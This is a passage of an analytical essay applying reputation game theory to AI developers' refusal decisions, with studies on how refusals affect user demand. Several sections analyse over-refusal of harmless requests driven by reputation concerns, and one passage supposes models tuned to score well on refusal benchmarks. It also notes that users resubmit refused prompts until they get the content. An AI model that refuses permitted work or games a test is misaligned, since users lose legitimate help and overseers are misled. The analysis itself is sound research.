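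The seventh grant would therefore end the developer's business, so the developer would refuse the seventh request for the same reason. The seventh university would then stay away too, as would the sixth, and so on back to the first. A developer that everyone knew to be careful would earn 1 in every period, but with a 1% doubt it earns nothing. With a doubt of one in a million, the chain has 21 steps instead of eight, and the developer still earns nothing.

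Patience helped the developer in the earlier models but harms it here. Wolitzky calculates that distorting the service is worthwhile if δ is above (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), which is 0.75 in this example. A less patient developer would answer correctly and keep its customers unless it had an unlucky run.

The calculation assumes that customers always come once they know the developer is careful. Without this assumption, customers sometimes come in some equilibria, but the careful developer's payoff still approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee doesn't protect the developer, because when a customer leaves, the developer can't show what it would have done.

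### Which games have this problem

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify general conditions that produce this result in *When is Reputation Bad?* Customers must be free to leave, and what they see after leaving must not depend on the long-run player's conduct. They come only if they think a helpful action is likely enough. Every helpful action the player could be willing to take must sometimes look like the work of a bad type, as granting a harmless request does. The player must also be able to make that impression less likely by doing something customers don't want. Ely and colleagues call this a temptation, even though it may bring no immediate gain. If leaving is also the worst that customers can do to the player, and bad types are likely enough relative to types committed to helping, a very patient player earns at most about what it would get with no customers.

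Many AI customers don't meet these conditions, because borderline requests are a small part of their work. Suppose drafting and coding bring the university another 0.6 per period. Even a developer that always refuses borderline requests, or always grants them, is then worth 0.1 to the university. The university therefore signs up either way, and a careful developer can answer correctly without fear of losing its business. A virology laboratory or a firm that tests computer systems for security holes is more likely to meet the conditions, because borderline requests may be most of its work.

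Developers often set a filter in advance instead of judging each request, and the reputation model can cover this too. Ely and colleagues consider a player who secretly chooses a setting on a scale, where higher settings make a good public signal more likely relative to a bad one. With only two signals, the conditions for bad reputation hold exactly when customers dislike both ends of the scale. A safety filter fits if outsiders notice only whether the AI produces an alarming answer, and customers want neither the loosest filter nor the strictest. The trust game doesn't fit because its customers want the strictest setting, so a developer that tries to look better also serves them better.

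In another of their examples, students see a teacher's earlier evaluations before deciding whether to enrol. Good teaching earns good evaluations 90% of the time and poor teaching 10% of the time, but the teacher can also manipulate the evaluations so they are always good. A teacher who fears that one more bad evaluation will stop students from enrolling will manipulate them, and then has no reason to teach well. Students foresee this and don't enrol. Public scores for refusing harmful prompts could create a similar problem if developers can tune a model to the test. A developer that was sure of a good score would have less reason to improve the model's judgement elsewhere.

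### What would keep customers from leaving

The most direct remedy is to show afterwards that a request was harmless. If outsiders learned this with certainty, granting the request wouldn't hurt the developer's reputation, because a careful developer and a lax one would both have granted it.

In theory, even nearly certain evidence doesn't solve the problem. Ely and colleagues let later motorists see whether each repaired car works, and their result holds as long as this evidence has any chance of being wrong. In the AI example, suppose a reviewer classifies requests correctly 99% of the time. Granting a request that the reviewer calls harmless then raises the odds that the developer is lax by about 1%, instead of doubling them. The developer would have to grant more than 500 such requests in a row to drive universities away, yet the backward reasoning still applies to the first one. Few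 people reason through 500 steps, so this prediction deserves at least as much suspicion as Selten's induction. A good reviewer would probably help a real developer a great deal.

Screening customers in advance, as Anthropic does before it adjusts safeguards for a laboratory, could have a similar effect. If outsiders trust the screening, an answer to an approved laboratory is weak evidence of how the company would answer an unscreened customer.

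Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for evidence about the request. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers tell clients how much money different jars of coins held. The advisers gained if clients overestimated a particular jar, but clients also rated them. Concern for these ratings curbed the exaggeration when advisers didn't have to disclose their conflict of interest, but advisers who had to disclose it skewed their estimates. If an AI developer admits that it profits from granting requests, this might likewise lead customers to expect bias without improving the developer's decisions.

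Long-lived customers can also prevent the collapse, as Ely and Välimäki show for models where everyone has long-run objectives. In the AI example, a university that planned to stay could accept one period of useless service to learn the developer's type. In that period, a careful developer would refuse and a lax one would grant, and the university would lose 0.5 on average. With a 99% chance that the developer is careful and δ = 0.9, the university's expected gain from later periods is about 8.9, far more than the 0.5 it would lose.

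This remedy has limits if the developer can't tell which requests are harmful. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) studies a recommender who may have no expertise. The ignorant recommender's concern for reputation never benefits the consumer, and it can make the market break down completely even if the consumer is long-lived. A company with a poor classifier might similarly refuse all requests on some subjects to hide its ignorance, and its customers would gain nothing by waiting for it to prove itself.

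A few customers who can't leave may be enough to prevent the collapse. Suppose some universities are locked in because moving their data would cost too much, and everyone sees how the developer handles their requests. After eight grants the other universities leave, but they return as soon as the developer refuses a harmful request from one that stayed, which takes two periods on average. The developer therefore loses at most about 2 in business by granting a harmless request. Refusing it lowers the developer's payoff by 3, from 1 to −2, so a careful developer answers correctly and the collapse never starts. Lock-in weakened the punishment for concessions in the trust game, but here it lets a careful developer recover from bad luck.

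The developer could also compensate customers. Ely and colleagues let the mechanic give motorists money along with the repair. If the gift is large enough to attract motorists even when the mechanic does nothing but tune-ups, the market can survive, while a smaller gift changes nothing. In the AI example, the threshold is 0.5. In their equilibrium, one gift is enough to prove the mechanic honest, because a crooked mechanic never makes one. A lax AI company might well copy the offer, and the developer would then have to keep paying.

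Customers may also believe that some developers answer correctly on principle, regardless of the effect on their reputation. This differs from a commitment to refuse everything, which would be useless to these customers. By Wolitzky's formula, universities always sign up if they think the probability of meeting a principled developer is above one third, even if all the others might be lax. A patient careful developer can then earn close to 1. But when the probabilities of meeting a principled developer and a lax one are both small, the first must be far larger than the second to prevent the collapse.

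### Advisers who avoid looking biased

Unlike Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, who loses customers, the adviser in Stephen Morris's earlier model, *Political Correctness* (2001), keeps the client, but the advice becomes worthless. Wolitzky summarises the model. A decision-maker wants to choose whichever of two options suits the circumstances, which only the adviser knows. A good adviser wants the same thing, while a biased one wants the same option whatever the circumstances. The decision-maker and adviser meet twice, and both kinds of adviser care much more about the second meeting.

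In the first meeting, neither adviser conveys any information. If the two kinds of adviser gave different advice, one recommendation would make the adviser look less biased, so both would give it whatever the circumstances. The good adviser does this to be believed later, when the stakes are higher.

A similar problem could arise if a regulator asked an AI developer whether a certain kind of biological question was safe to answer. If the regulator suspected that some companies would call anything safe to sell more subscriptions, a company with good intentions could call a harmless question dangerous to earn the regulator's trust for a more important decision. The regulator would learn little from the warning and might impose an unnecessary restriction on every company.

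The adviser in Morris's model wants a good reputation only because it makes later advice more persuasive. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), which Wolitzky also describes, a financial adviser's pay depends directly on looking clever. If one asset is much more likely to be the right purchase, the adviser may not recommend the other even when private information favours it, because the unusual recommendation would look like a mistake.

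### Evidence from a laboratory and a repair market

The collapse of the whole market is a strong prediction, and experimental evidence doesn't support it well. In *Is reputation good or bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) varied whether short-run players could see the past choices of a long-run player, whom a reputation could either help or harm. Reputation seldom harmed the long-run player, and it helped less than the theory suggests. Concern for other people's payoffs overwhelmed concern for reputation when the two conflicted.

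This is a plausible reason for the mechanic's market to survive. A mechanic who dislikes cheating customers will replace a ruined engine even if doing so looks bad, and customers who expect this will keep coming. The finding applies less clearly to AI companies. Their staff may care about the biologist with a vaccine study, but they usually set one filter for millions of users and never meet the people it blocks.

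Real customers may also push an expert toward leniency. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines California's vehicle emission inspections, where a mechanic decides whether a car passes. Consumers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed, and demand also depended on a firm's failure rate across all its customers. An inspector therefore gains by looking lenient. An AI developer would be in the same position if users chose the model that refused them least, so the bad-reputation model applies only if the audience worries more about lax answers than about unhelpful ones.

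### Deterring abuse or driving away legitimate users

In the deterrence game, the developer does best when no one makes requests, but in the bad-reputation game, having no requests means the business has failed. If borderline requests fall after a company tightens its safeguards, either game could explain the drop, and one would have to know which users stopped asking to tell which game applies.

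The deterrence game describes a stricter filter on hacking questions well if the filter discourages criminals. But criminals with little to lose will keep trying, while security professionals have deadlines and can buy another company's model, so they may leave first. Most of the requests the filter deterred would then be harmless.

The bad-reputation model fits best where outsiders can't tell whether a request is harmful, as in much of biology and computer security. It fits poorly where the harm, or lack of it, is obvious. Nobody would think a company lax for answering a question about cooking, or overcautious for refusing to give a recipe for nerve gas, so refusing obviously harmless questions wouldn't improve its reputation. The model also doesn't fit Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War well, because the company publicly named the uses it was excluding and outsiders could form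 their own view of them.

Over-refusal alone is weak evidence that a developer is protecting its reputation, because an inaccurate filter or a fear of lawsuits would produce it too. If reputation is the reason, over-refusal should be more common where the public is watching. Lipphardt and colleagues found that chatbot websites held back more often than the same companies' APIs, which is consistent with this explanation because journalists and ordinary users mostly see the websites. But the websites also serve the general public, including teenagers, while business customers can add their own safeguards, so the companies might have made the websites more cautious even if they weren't concerned about their reputations.

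## How refusals change demand

In the trust game, a developer refuses because customers entrust more to a developer they expect to refuse. Most of the available evidence on refusals and demand, however, concerns a different group: users whose own requests a model has just turned down. Their reactions are easy to observe in chat logs, and they show the loss from a refusal before any gain from a better reputation.

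### How refused users react

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons that each used a single prompt, and trained a classifier to sort the answers. The categories include ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical refusals, where it lacks an ability or information.

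| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users disliked it when a model was unable to help, and disliked it more when the model declined on ethical grounds. After Pasch controlled for the models involved and the length and relevance of the answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

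The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive prompts. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. They won 17% of the time on prompts flagged for hate, though there were only 41 of these, and 15% on prompts flagged for illicit activity. Even in these two categories, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool hadn't flagged, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games, so part of the overall penalty probably reflects over-refusal. The voters were also people who chose to visit a site for testing chatbots, and their votes don't show why they preferred one answer.

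In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 American participants judged 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. For each query, the researchers gave participants a harmless or malicious motive and showed them one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance, or a full answer. Participants rated the response on several scales, including how willing they would be to use the model again. They liked full answers best, whatever the motive, although the researchers couldn't check how seriously people played the malicious roles.

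Partial compliance did best among the alternatives to a full answer, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. In partial compliance, the model gives general information without usable details and without indicating that it is refusing. This may please the requester, but it makes the refusal harder for outsiders to recognise.

In the noisy version of the trust game, a developer known to be strategic can earn up to 1.86 per period if 90% of refusals and 20% of concessions get good reports. If vague answers reduce the share of refusals that get good reports to 60%, its maximum falls to 1, the same as it would earn by granting every request. A developer that wants credit for refusing may therefore have to refuse more openly than its users would like.

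### Whether refused users leave

Votes and ratings don't show whether people stop using a model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect the chance that a user sends another message in the same conversation. Because models generate text with some randomness, a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. The study compares such conversations to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the prompt. This works if the comparison accounts for everything else that influences both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.

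Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The effect also depended on the users. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts.

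Comparing users who were refused with everyone else can exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who write risky prompts often leave early anyway. For one model, Koala-13b, the raw difference of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

These figures suggest that everyday refusals reduce total demand for a developer's product only slightly. In Pasch's data, 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals. If each one lowered the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, the average across all conversations would fall by less than 0.3 points. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different sites, and the loss would be larger if refusals went mainly to the customers who pay the most. Kireyev's data also can't show how many users cancelled a subscription, or how many closed a conversation and came back the next day.

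Many users try again after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model generate a new response that often contained the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request.

This persistence is a problem for the deterrence game, where a refusal lowers the requester's payoff by 1. If a failed attempt lowers it by just 0.05 and a success raises it by 1, another attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of refusal is above 95%. A model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 11% chance of refusing ten attempts in a row. Refusing most of the time doesn't discourage a patient user unless the developer also limits repeated attempts or suspends accounts.

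### The missing evidence on other customers

The trust game depends on the reaction of a customer who is a third party, such as a hospital that learns how a developer treated somebody else's request. Neither Pasch nor Zheng and colleagues measured that reaction. Pasch's voters had written the prompts themselves, and Zheng's participants took the role of the person asking. A hospital may be annoyed when the model refuses its own question and still want the developer to refuse a stranger who asks for the hospital's patient records.

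Small gains from many other customers could exceed the cost of a refusal. If a refusal loses the developer a $20-a-month subscription, the developer breaks even when 1,000 other customers each spend two cents more a month because of it. But those customers have to hear about the refusal, and most refusals happen in private conversations. The surge in Claude downloads during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War is closer to the relevant evidence, because the new users had not made the request that Anthropic refused.

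To test this more directly, researchers could show business customers the records of two otherwise similar developers, one of which had refused a larger number of harmful requests from other people, and ask how much data they would entrust to each. Varying the kind of request would show whether customers reward all refusals or only those that protect them.

### Strict and lax suppliers

A refused user can also go to a different developer, and developers differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research in May 2026, and the share each model refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Refusal rates could be predicted from a model's provider but not from the provider's jurisdiction. Three models failed to refuse even the prompts included as ones every model should refuse.

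Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how such differences affect market shares. They used data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model both which prompts users choose to write and which model they prefer, given that it might refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often. This let lower-quality open-source models compete for users with risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated than it would have been otherwise. The estimate comes from choices between answers on a website, where switching models is much easier than it is for a business.

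A developer that refuses a request loses a sale, but may prevent little harm if the requester finds help elsewhere. For example, if 90% of refused requesters turn to a rival whose help is 80% as useful to them, refusing prevents only 28% of the harm that granting the requests would have caused. Refusing prevents more harm if the developer's model is much better than the alternatives, as it might be for a difficult biology question.

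Lax rivals make it easier for a strict developer to build a reputation for refusing. In the deterrence game, suppose a rival will always grant the request, but its weaker model is worth 0.6 to the requester instead of 1. A requester who tries the strict developer first gets 1 if the developer grants the request. If the developer refuses, the requester gets −1 from the refusal and then 0.6 from the rival, for a total of −0.4. Going straight to the rival is worth 0.6, so any chance of refusal above 29% deters the requester from trying the strict developer first, compared with 50% without the rival.

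Each refusal now raises the developer's reputation by a factor of at least 3.5, because requesters ask only when they think a refusal is unlikely. A developer that always refuses and starts with a reputation of 1% can therefore receive at most three requests, compared with six without a rival. The requests stop sooner, but an outsider can't conclude from this that fewer people are getting the harmful help.

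In the trust game, displacement makes a refusal less valuable to a customer who wants less harm in the world, because the requester goes to a rival instead. Displacement doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to protect its own records, since a rival can't hand over data it doesn't have. The case for refusing as a way to win trust is therefore stronger when the request threatens the customer's own interests than when it threatens the public.

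A rule that made all developers refuse the same requests would reduce displacement, if regulators could enforce it on open-source models that people run on their own computers. But Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that uniform rules could increase market concentration. Users with risky prompts would no longer have a reason to accept a lower-quality model, so more of them would choose proprietary models. The rule would also make refusals less informative, since even a strategic developer would have to refuse.

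### How competition can strengthen a reputation

Competition can also give developers more reason to behave well, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner 2002) starts from the problem that a monopolist with an excellent reputation has little reason to keep making an effort, because its customers blame bad results on luck.

In Hörner's model, customers compare a firm with its rivals as well as judging it on its own record. In one example, good firms succeed 70% of the time if they make an effort, bad firms succeed 35% of the time, and 5% of new firms are good. After ten successes in a row, customers are 98% sure that a firm is good. One failure lowers this only to 96%, which would hardly hurt a monopolist. But customers are now 99% sure that a rival that succeeded again is good. If both charge the same price, all of the first firm's customers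 do better by switching.

A good firm therefore has a strong reason to keep making an effort, however good its reputation already is. This incentive also depends on prices rising as the firm builds its record. In the same illustration, effort costs 0.1 per customer. A new firm charges −0.1, meaning it pays customers to try it, and a firm with a very long record charges about 0.23. *Reputation and Turnover* (Rob and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies a similar form of discipline in a market with two firms, where customers punish one by switching to the other.

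The discipline is harsh on good firms. If each has a 70% chance of success, 30% of them lose all their customers each period despite doing nothing wrong. Hörner also considers firms that keep some customers after a failure by cutting their prices. This hurts unlucky firms less, but it weakens the incentive to make an effort.

Small switching costs can remove the discipline altogether. In the illustration, a customer gains only about 0.01 in the next period by choosing a firm at 99% over one at 96%. A hospital would not move its patient records for a gain that small, but a business that sends each task to whichever model suits it best could switch much more readily.

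Customers in Hörner's model also agree about what counts as a good result, whereas AI customers don't. A hospital may leave a developer that grants harmful requests, while a user with a risky prompt may leave one that refuses. Competition strengthens the incentive to refuse only if the first group brings in more business than the second. The users who can switch most easily are often individuals using a chat interface, and the Arena votes suggest they dislike refusals.

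### How competition can weaken a reputation

Price competition may destroy the profits that make a reputation worth keeping. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, considers firms that earn a premium by maintaining high quality. In earlier models, customers could protect quality by refusing to buy from any firm that charged too little to have a reason to maintain it. Kranton argues that rational customers might accept a lower price. A firm's temptation to cheat depends on what it would save today and the future profits it would lose, and a temporary discount does not directly change either.

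Suppose an AI developer offers new customers a discount for one period. The customers can still expect the developer to refuse harmful requests if it will keep their business afterwards at a profitable price. The discount therefore attracts customers without making the developer less credible. But its rivals have the same incentive, and if they all keep undercutting one another, the future profits disappear.

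The trust game shows how much this could matter. A developer that customers trust earns 2 per period by refusing and would earn 1 after a known concession. Suppose competition permanently lowers what trusted developers earn by *x*, but leaves the payoff after a concession unchanged. Granting a request still brings in 1 more today, but the later loss is now only 1 − *x* per period. With certain detection, the developer refuses only if

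δ ≥ 1/(2 − *x*).

The required discount factor is 0.5 without price competition, 0.67 if *x* is 0.5, and 0.91 if *x* is 0.9. If *x* reaches 1, no developer is patient enough.

Hörner and Kranton reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how customers interpret a low price. In Hörner's model, customers take a price below equilibrium as a sign that the firm will make little effort. Hörner defends this belief by assuming that prices are already as low as they can be without removing the incentive for effort, but admits that sophisticated customers might interpret a discount differently. Kranton assumes that customers work out what the firm would gain from behaving well after the discount.

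In Hörner's model, firms behave well because customers leave after one disappointment, while in Kranton's, firms undercut one another because a customer they win today is likely to stay. Large AI contracts may resemble Kranton's case, since a business that has built its software around one model is slow to switch and therefore valuable to win.

Fixed prices remove this problem. In Wolitzky's *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (2026), several sellers choose the quality of their products, and buyers see only an imperfect signal of each product's quality before deciding what to buy. With a single seller, buyers must sometimes refuse to buy, because a seller certain of a sale would supply poor quality. With more sellers, a poor product is less likely to have the best signal, so sellers gain less by cutting quality. Buyers can then accept weaker signals and trade more often. This result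 doesn't require sellers to have reputations, but it fails if the signals are too noisy. It could apply to a government agency with a fixed budget that compares several developers' safeguards.

Experimental evidence supports the distinction between competition on price and competition on quality. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) studied experts who know better than their customers which service is needed. The experts cheated customers significantly more often when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though they could build reputations. In *Imperfect competition and commitment*, Bar-Isaac (2004) shows that the overall effect of competition need not run in one direction, because competition changes the profits from good behaviour, from bad behaviour and from cheating once. The number of AI developers is therefore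 a poor guide to whether competition makes their refusals more credible.

### Customers who want an AI that can't defect

Some customers might choose a restrictive AI because it changes how other people treat them. For example, a company could use an AI agent that cannot break an agreement so its trading partners feel safe. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study whether demand for such an AI would last. Their model includes the agents that users choose to act for them but no developer with a record of past refusals.

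People meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives one player's material payoffs in Ao and Wu's numerical example.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction of 3 when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, and they prefer it to exploiting a cooperative partner. Nobody can tell which type another person is. Without AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everyone defects and gets 1.

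Before playing, each person chooses an AI agent. The "moral" AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI lets its user cooperate or defect. Each player sees which kind the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI cooperates, because they get 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. A selfish person defects and gets 5.

Suppose nobody uses the moral AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gets 6 when meeting another conditional cooperator and 0 when meeting a selfish person. If the share of conditional cooperators is *x*, adopting yields 6*x* on average, while keeping the unconstrained AI yields 1. Adoption therefore begins only when *x* is above 1/6, or about 17%. When *x* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI allows some cooperation that could not happen without it.

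Only some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. It helps its user by reassuring conditional cooperators who still have the unconstrained AI. As more of them switch, fewer remain to reassure, while selfish people are as dangerous as before. When *x* is 30%, adoption stops at 53% of the conditional cooperators, or 16% of the whole population.

Ao and Wu then assume that types with higher material payoffs, which exclude the extra satisfaction from cooperating, become more common over time. The table applies their formulas to the example.

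| Conditional cooperators | Population using the moral AI | Average payoff of selfish people | Average payoff of conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 1/6 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Selfish people do better because they can exploit users of the moral AI. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, which reduces demand for the moral AI, until the share approaches 1/6 and adoption approaches zero. Without AI, a population that started with 40% conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, since everyone would have defected and earned the same. With the moral AI available, the population cooperates for a while but ends up with fewer people willing to cooperate.

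The share of conditional cooperators falls less if the AI's constraint is harder to see. If each player has only a 50% chance of seeing which AI the other uses, players stop adopting the moral AI when that share reaches one third. A slightly unreliable constraint makes the share fall further. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, it remains attractive until the share falls to about 15.5%, because its user still looks trustworthy and can occasionally exploit someone.

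In the model, developers affect the outcome mainly by influencing whether people can identify the constraint and believe it. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, under which an AI agent describes its identity, provider, version and capabilities. A trading partner could use this description to identify the AI, but it doesn't certify what the AI will refuse to do. For that, the partner would still have to rely on tests, outside evaluators or the developer's reputation for keeping its constraints in place.

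### Refusing to deal with unconstrained agents

In the basic model, people can't avoid a partner who might exploit them. Ao and Wu also consider a version where either person can decline to deal after seeing the other's AI. Suppose both get 0.5 when that happens. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and declines to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because they get 3 by cooperating and would get only 0.5 if everyone turned them away. Both types earn the same, so the share of conditional cooperators stops falling.

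But the right to decline doesn't guarantee this outcome. When *x* is above 1/6, there is also an equilibrium in which moral-AI users deal with everyone. In this equilibrium, one sixth of unconstrained-AI users are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with moral-AI users. Dealing with an unconstrained-AI user is therefore worth 6 × 1/6 = 1 to a conditional cooperator with the moral AI, which is more than the 0.5 from declining. Selfish people therefore keep the unconstrained AI and continue to exploit moral-AI users, and the share of conditional cooperators falls as before.

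In some equilibria, selfish people can even earn more than conditional cooperators when the share of conditional cooperators is one at which nobody would adopt the moral AI in the basic model. Suppose 10% of people are conditional cooperators, and all of them use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else. They avoid exploitation but earn 0.5 in nine meetings out of ten, for an average material payoff of 0.75. Selfish people earn 1 when they meet one another and 0.5 when a conditional cooperator refuses, for an average of 0.95. The conditional cooperators still prefer the moral AI because they get extra satisfaction from cooperating with one another.

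The long-run result therefore depends on which equilibrium people expect. Adopting the moral AI is worthwhile for a selfish person who expects everyone to refuse to deal with unconstrained agents, but not for one who expects others to deal with them anyway. A large company or a trading platform could try to coordinate these expectations by accepting only agents with certain constraints, but it would have to give up business with everyone else until enough of them switched.

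## Requests from a powerful repeat customer

Most of the requesters and customers in the models discussed so far are short-lived. A defence ministry comes back year after year, so it can accept a loss now to get better terms later. It may also want a reputation for never letting a supplier set conditions.

### A requester that can afford to keep asking

In the deterrence game, a short-lived requester stays away when the chance of a refusal is above 50%. A ministry with a discount factor of 0.9 is harder to deter. Suppose a developer that gives way once will always give way afterwards, because the concession reveals that it is strategic. A successful request then gives the ministry a payoff of 1 in every period, or 10 in total after discounting, while a failed one gives it −1. Asking is worthwhile unless the chance of a refusal is above 10/11, or about 91%.

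Each refusal also changes the ministry's beliefs less. A refusal that it considered 91% likely raises the developer's reputation by only a tenth. A developer whose reputation starts at 1% may therefore have to refuse 48 such requests, compared with six from short-lived requesters. If all 48 come at the start, a developer with δ = 0.99 averages only 0.85 per period, compared with 1.82 if it has to refuse only six. A ministry that plans several attempts may persist even longer, since it will accept a near-certain refusal now for a good chance of a concession later.

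Levine and Fudenberg concluded that their guarantee doesn't extend to games between two long-lived players. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt 1992; journal version 1993) proved that it does hold for one class of these games, those with conflicting interests. In such a game, the action the developer would most like to commit to leaves the other side with its minmax payoff, which is the most that side can secure when the developer tries to keep its payoff as low as possible.

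The deterrence game belongs to this class. A ministry that expects certain refusal gets 0 by not asking, and the developer cannot push its payoff lower, so giving up is safe. Because the ministry discounts distant gains, it keeps asking only if it hopes for a concession fairly soon, and every stretch of refusals weakens that hope. A sufficiently patient developer therefore earns at least its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

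"Sufficiently patient" here means patient relative to the ministry. Schmidt finds that when both sides might be committed, the advantage goes to the side that is much more patient or much more likely to be committed. Governments outlast most companies, which favours the ministry. But a minister who expects to leave office in two years may be less patient than the developer.

The guarantee can fail in the trust game, which is not a game of conflicting interests. A hospital that is certain the developer will refuse requests gets 3 by entrusting its records, above its minmax payoff of 1, so the developer could still make it worse off. Suppose 1% of developers are committed and 2% are opportunists, who refuse every request until the hospital entrusts its records and grant every request from then on. The other 97% are strategic and, in this equilibrium, always grant requests. A hospital that sees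 a refusal concludes that the developer is twice as likely to be an opportunist as committed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hospital gets 20 by holding back from a developer that keeps refusing and at most about 18 by entrusting its records.

The hospital therefore holds back, and further refusals never change its mind, because they don't show what the developer would do once trusted. A strategic developer gains nothing by refusing and earns 1 per period instead of 2, however patient it is. Short-lived customers, by contrast, would trust the developer after the first refusal, because they care only about whether it will refuse the current request.

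### Bargaining as a war of attrition

When both sides want a reputation for toughness, their dispute resembles a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give way. Abreu and Gul published the standard model in 2000, and *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses a version with fixed demands. Each side is either a type that never concedes or a flexible type that concedes when it has nothing more to gain by waiting.

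Suppose an agreement is worth 10, with 7 going to the side that holds out and 3 to the side that concedes. Delay reduces these values by 10% a month. A flexible side that waits another month loses 0.3 (10% of the 3 it could have had immediately) but gains 4 if its opponent concedes in that time. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding if its opponent's chance of conceding is 0.3/4, or 7.5% a month. In equilibrium each side concedes at this rate, and its reputation for never conceding grows by about 7.5% a month while it holds out.

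The two reputations must reach 100% at the same moment, because a flexible side won't keep fighting an opponent that it knows will never concede. If one side starts with a lower reputation, it has to catch up by conceding immediately with a probability of 1 minus the ratio of the lower reputation to the higher one. A developer with a reputation of 5% that faces a ministry with 20% therefore concedes immediately 75% of the time. If it doesn't, the ministry raises its estimate of the developer to 20%, and the two may then hold out for up to 21 months. The ministry can expect a payoff of 6 and the developer 3.

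Impatience also weakens a side's position. Suppose both sides start with a reputation of 10%, but the developer loses 20% of the value each month because it is short of cash. The ministry must then concede at 15% a month to make waiting worthwhile for the developer, so the ministry's reputation grows twice as fast as the developer's. To keep up, the developer has to concede immediately with a probability of 68%.

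Toughness also reduces the two sides' combined gain. If their reputations and patience are equal, each expects only 3 from an agreement worth 10, and they lose the remaining 4 to delay and deadlock.

### Several negotiations at once

A ministry usually negotiates with several AI developers, and a developer with several governments. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser consider a central player that bargains with two others at once. The central player has one type for both disputes, so if it gives way to one opponent, the other learns that it is flexible. They find that this never helps the central player and can hurt it.

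Suppose the ministry has a reputation of 10% and bargains with a tough developer at 20% and a softer one at 5%, under the same terms as before. If the two disputes were isolated, the ministry would expect 5 from the softer developer and 3 from the tough one. When both developers watch both disputes, its total falls from 8 to 6. A flexible ministry that waits another month delays both agreements, so it loses 0.6 instead of 0.3. It is willing to wait only if the softer developer concedes at 15% a month, twice the usual rate. The softer developer's reputation then grows fast enough to catch up with the ministry's without a concession at the start, so the ministry loses the benefit of that concession. The tough developer's expected payoff also falls, from 5 to about 3.7.

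The softer developer can gain when the ministry has a larger dispute with the tough developer. If that dispute is worth three times as much, the ministry gives way to both developers at the outset with a probability of 29%, and the softer developer's payoff rises from 3 to about 4.2. These effects disappear if the ministry starts with a reputation at least as high as each developer's.

Secrecy about who conceded doesn't necessarily protect the central player. In another version of the model, outsiders see that two parties have reached an agreement but not which one conceded. They still treat the agreement as evidence that the central player is flexible, which may lead the central player to concede immediately in the other dispute. A classified contract could have this effect if its existence is public.

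### From a contract to an ultimatum

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the best-documented case of an AI developer refusing a government. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mainly on facts neither side disputed.

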